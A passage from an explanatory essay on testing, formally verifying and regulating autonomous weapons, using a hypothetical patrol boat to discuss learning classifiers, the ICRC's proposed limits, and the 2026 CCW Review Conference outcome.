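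If only the patrol boat's classifier learns, the proof about the decision layer still holds, because the checker tried every report the classifier could send. But the measured error rates no longer apply. To show with 95% confidence that the boat misses no more than 5% of attackers, testers need 59 staged attacks in a row without a miss. To show with the same confidence that it mislabels no more than 2% of harmless craft, they need 149 harmless contacts in a row without an error. If the classifier updated itself every night, they would have to repeat both tests every day.

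If the boat also rewrote its own plans, the proof would no longer apply after the first change. The boat could run a model checker on each new plan and adopt only those that pass, which might be practical for a rule with three conditions but not for a program as slow to check as the humanoid robot's. The lawyers would also be approving plans before they were written, based on properties someone chose months earlier. A new plan might satisfy all of those properties and still do something the lawyers had not thought to forbid.

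The December 2025 text dealt with this by asking states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. Reaching Critical Will reports concern about the word "significantly". An engineer would share that concern, because a model checker requires a rule that specifies exactly which changes are forbidden. It would be easy to verify a stricter rule that the program never changes its area, time limit or permitted targets without a person's approval. But that rule would still allow the classifier to drift until it classified fishing boats as "attack craft", a permitted target.

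The safest arrangement is to freeze each boat's software while the boat is at sea. The boats collect data, engineers retrain the classifier ashore, testers measure it again, and the lawyers decide whether the change is material. This fits Article 36 and the American directive well, but it is slow. An enemy can hang nets on its attack boats in an afternoon, and if the navy needs three months to respond, its commanders will press for shorter tests or for learning at sea.

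### Limits that no test result would lift

The ICRC wants tests and reviews, but also prohibitions that would apply however well a weapon performs. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the testing requirements essential and proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that would restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

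The case for the ban on targeting people goes beyond error rates. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A better classifier might one day weaken that argument, but it would not address the ICRC's other worry, that armed groups, criminals or police forces will acquire these weapons and modify or misuse them. A proof applies only to the program that the engineers checked, so it would no longer hold if someone stole the weapon and deleted the condition about civilians.

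Human Rights Watch (2026) emphasised human control, including a chain of command in which a person can assess whether an attack is legal. In November, it joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for negotiations on a binding protocol. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch, the three groups argued that weapons with these capabilities are already reaching armed forces while states are still holding talks.

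Russia took the opposite position. It told the September meeting recorded by the United Nations that existing law already applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The first point is common ground. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that IHL governs autonomous weapons with or without a new treaty. But Russia's preference would continue to let each state judge its own weapons in private, as existing law does.

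The dispute went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A News reports that the expert group will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, so a binding protocol remains possible. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down.

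If states eventually adopt the ICRC's limits, technical evidence will become more useful because the weapon's classification tasks will be easier. The ICRC contrasts a warship, which is recognizable from one day to the next, with a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A camera cannot show from the outside who is on the bus, and a proof about the decision layer would not solve that problem.

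The limits would also put the patrol boat at a military disadvantage. A fishing boat filled with explosives is a military objective because of its use rather than its nature, and it may have people aboard. Under the ICRC's proposal, the patrol boat could detect, follow and warn it, but an officer would have to select it as a target. The officer could have little time to do so, because a boat travelling at 30 knots covers a nautical mile in two minutes.
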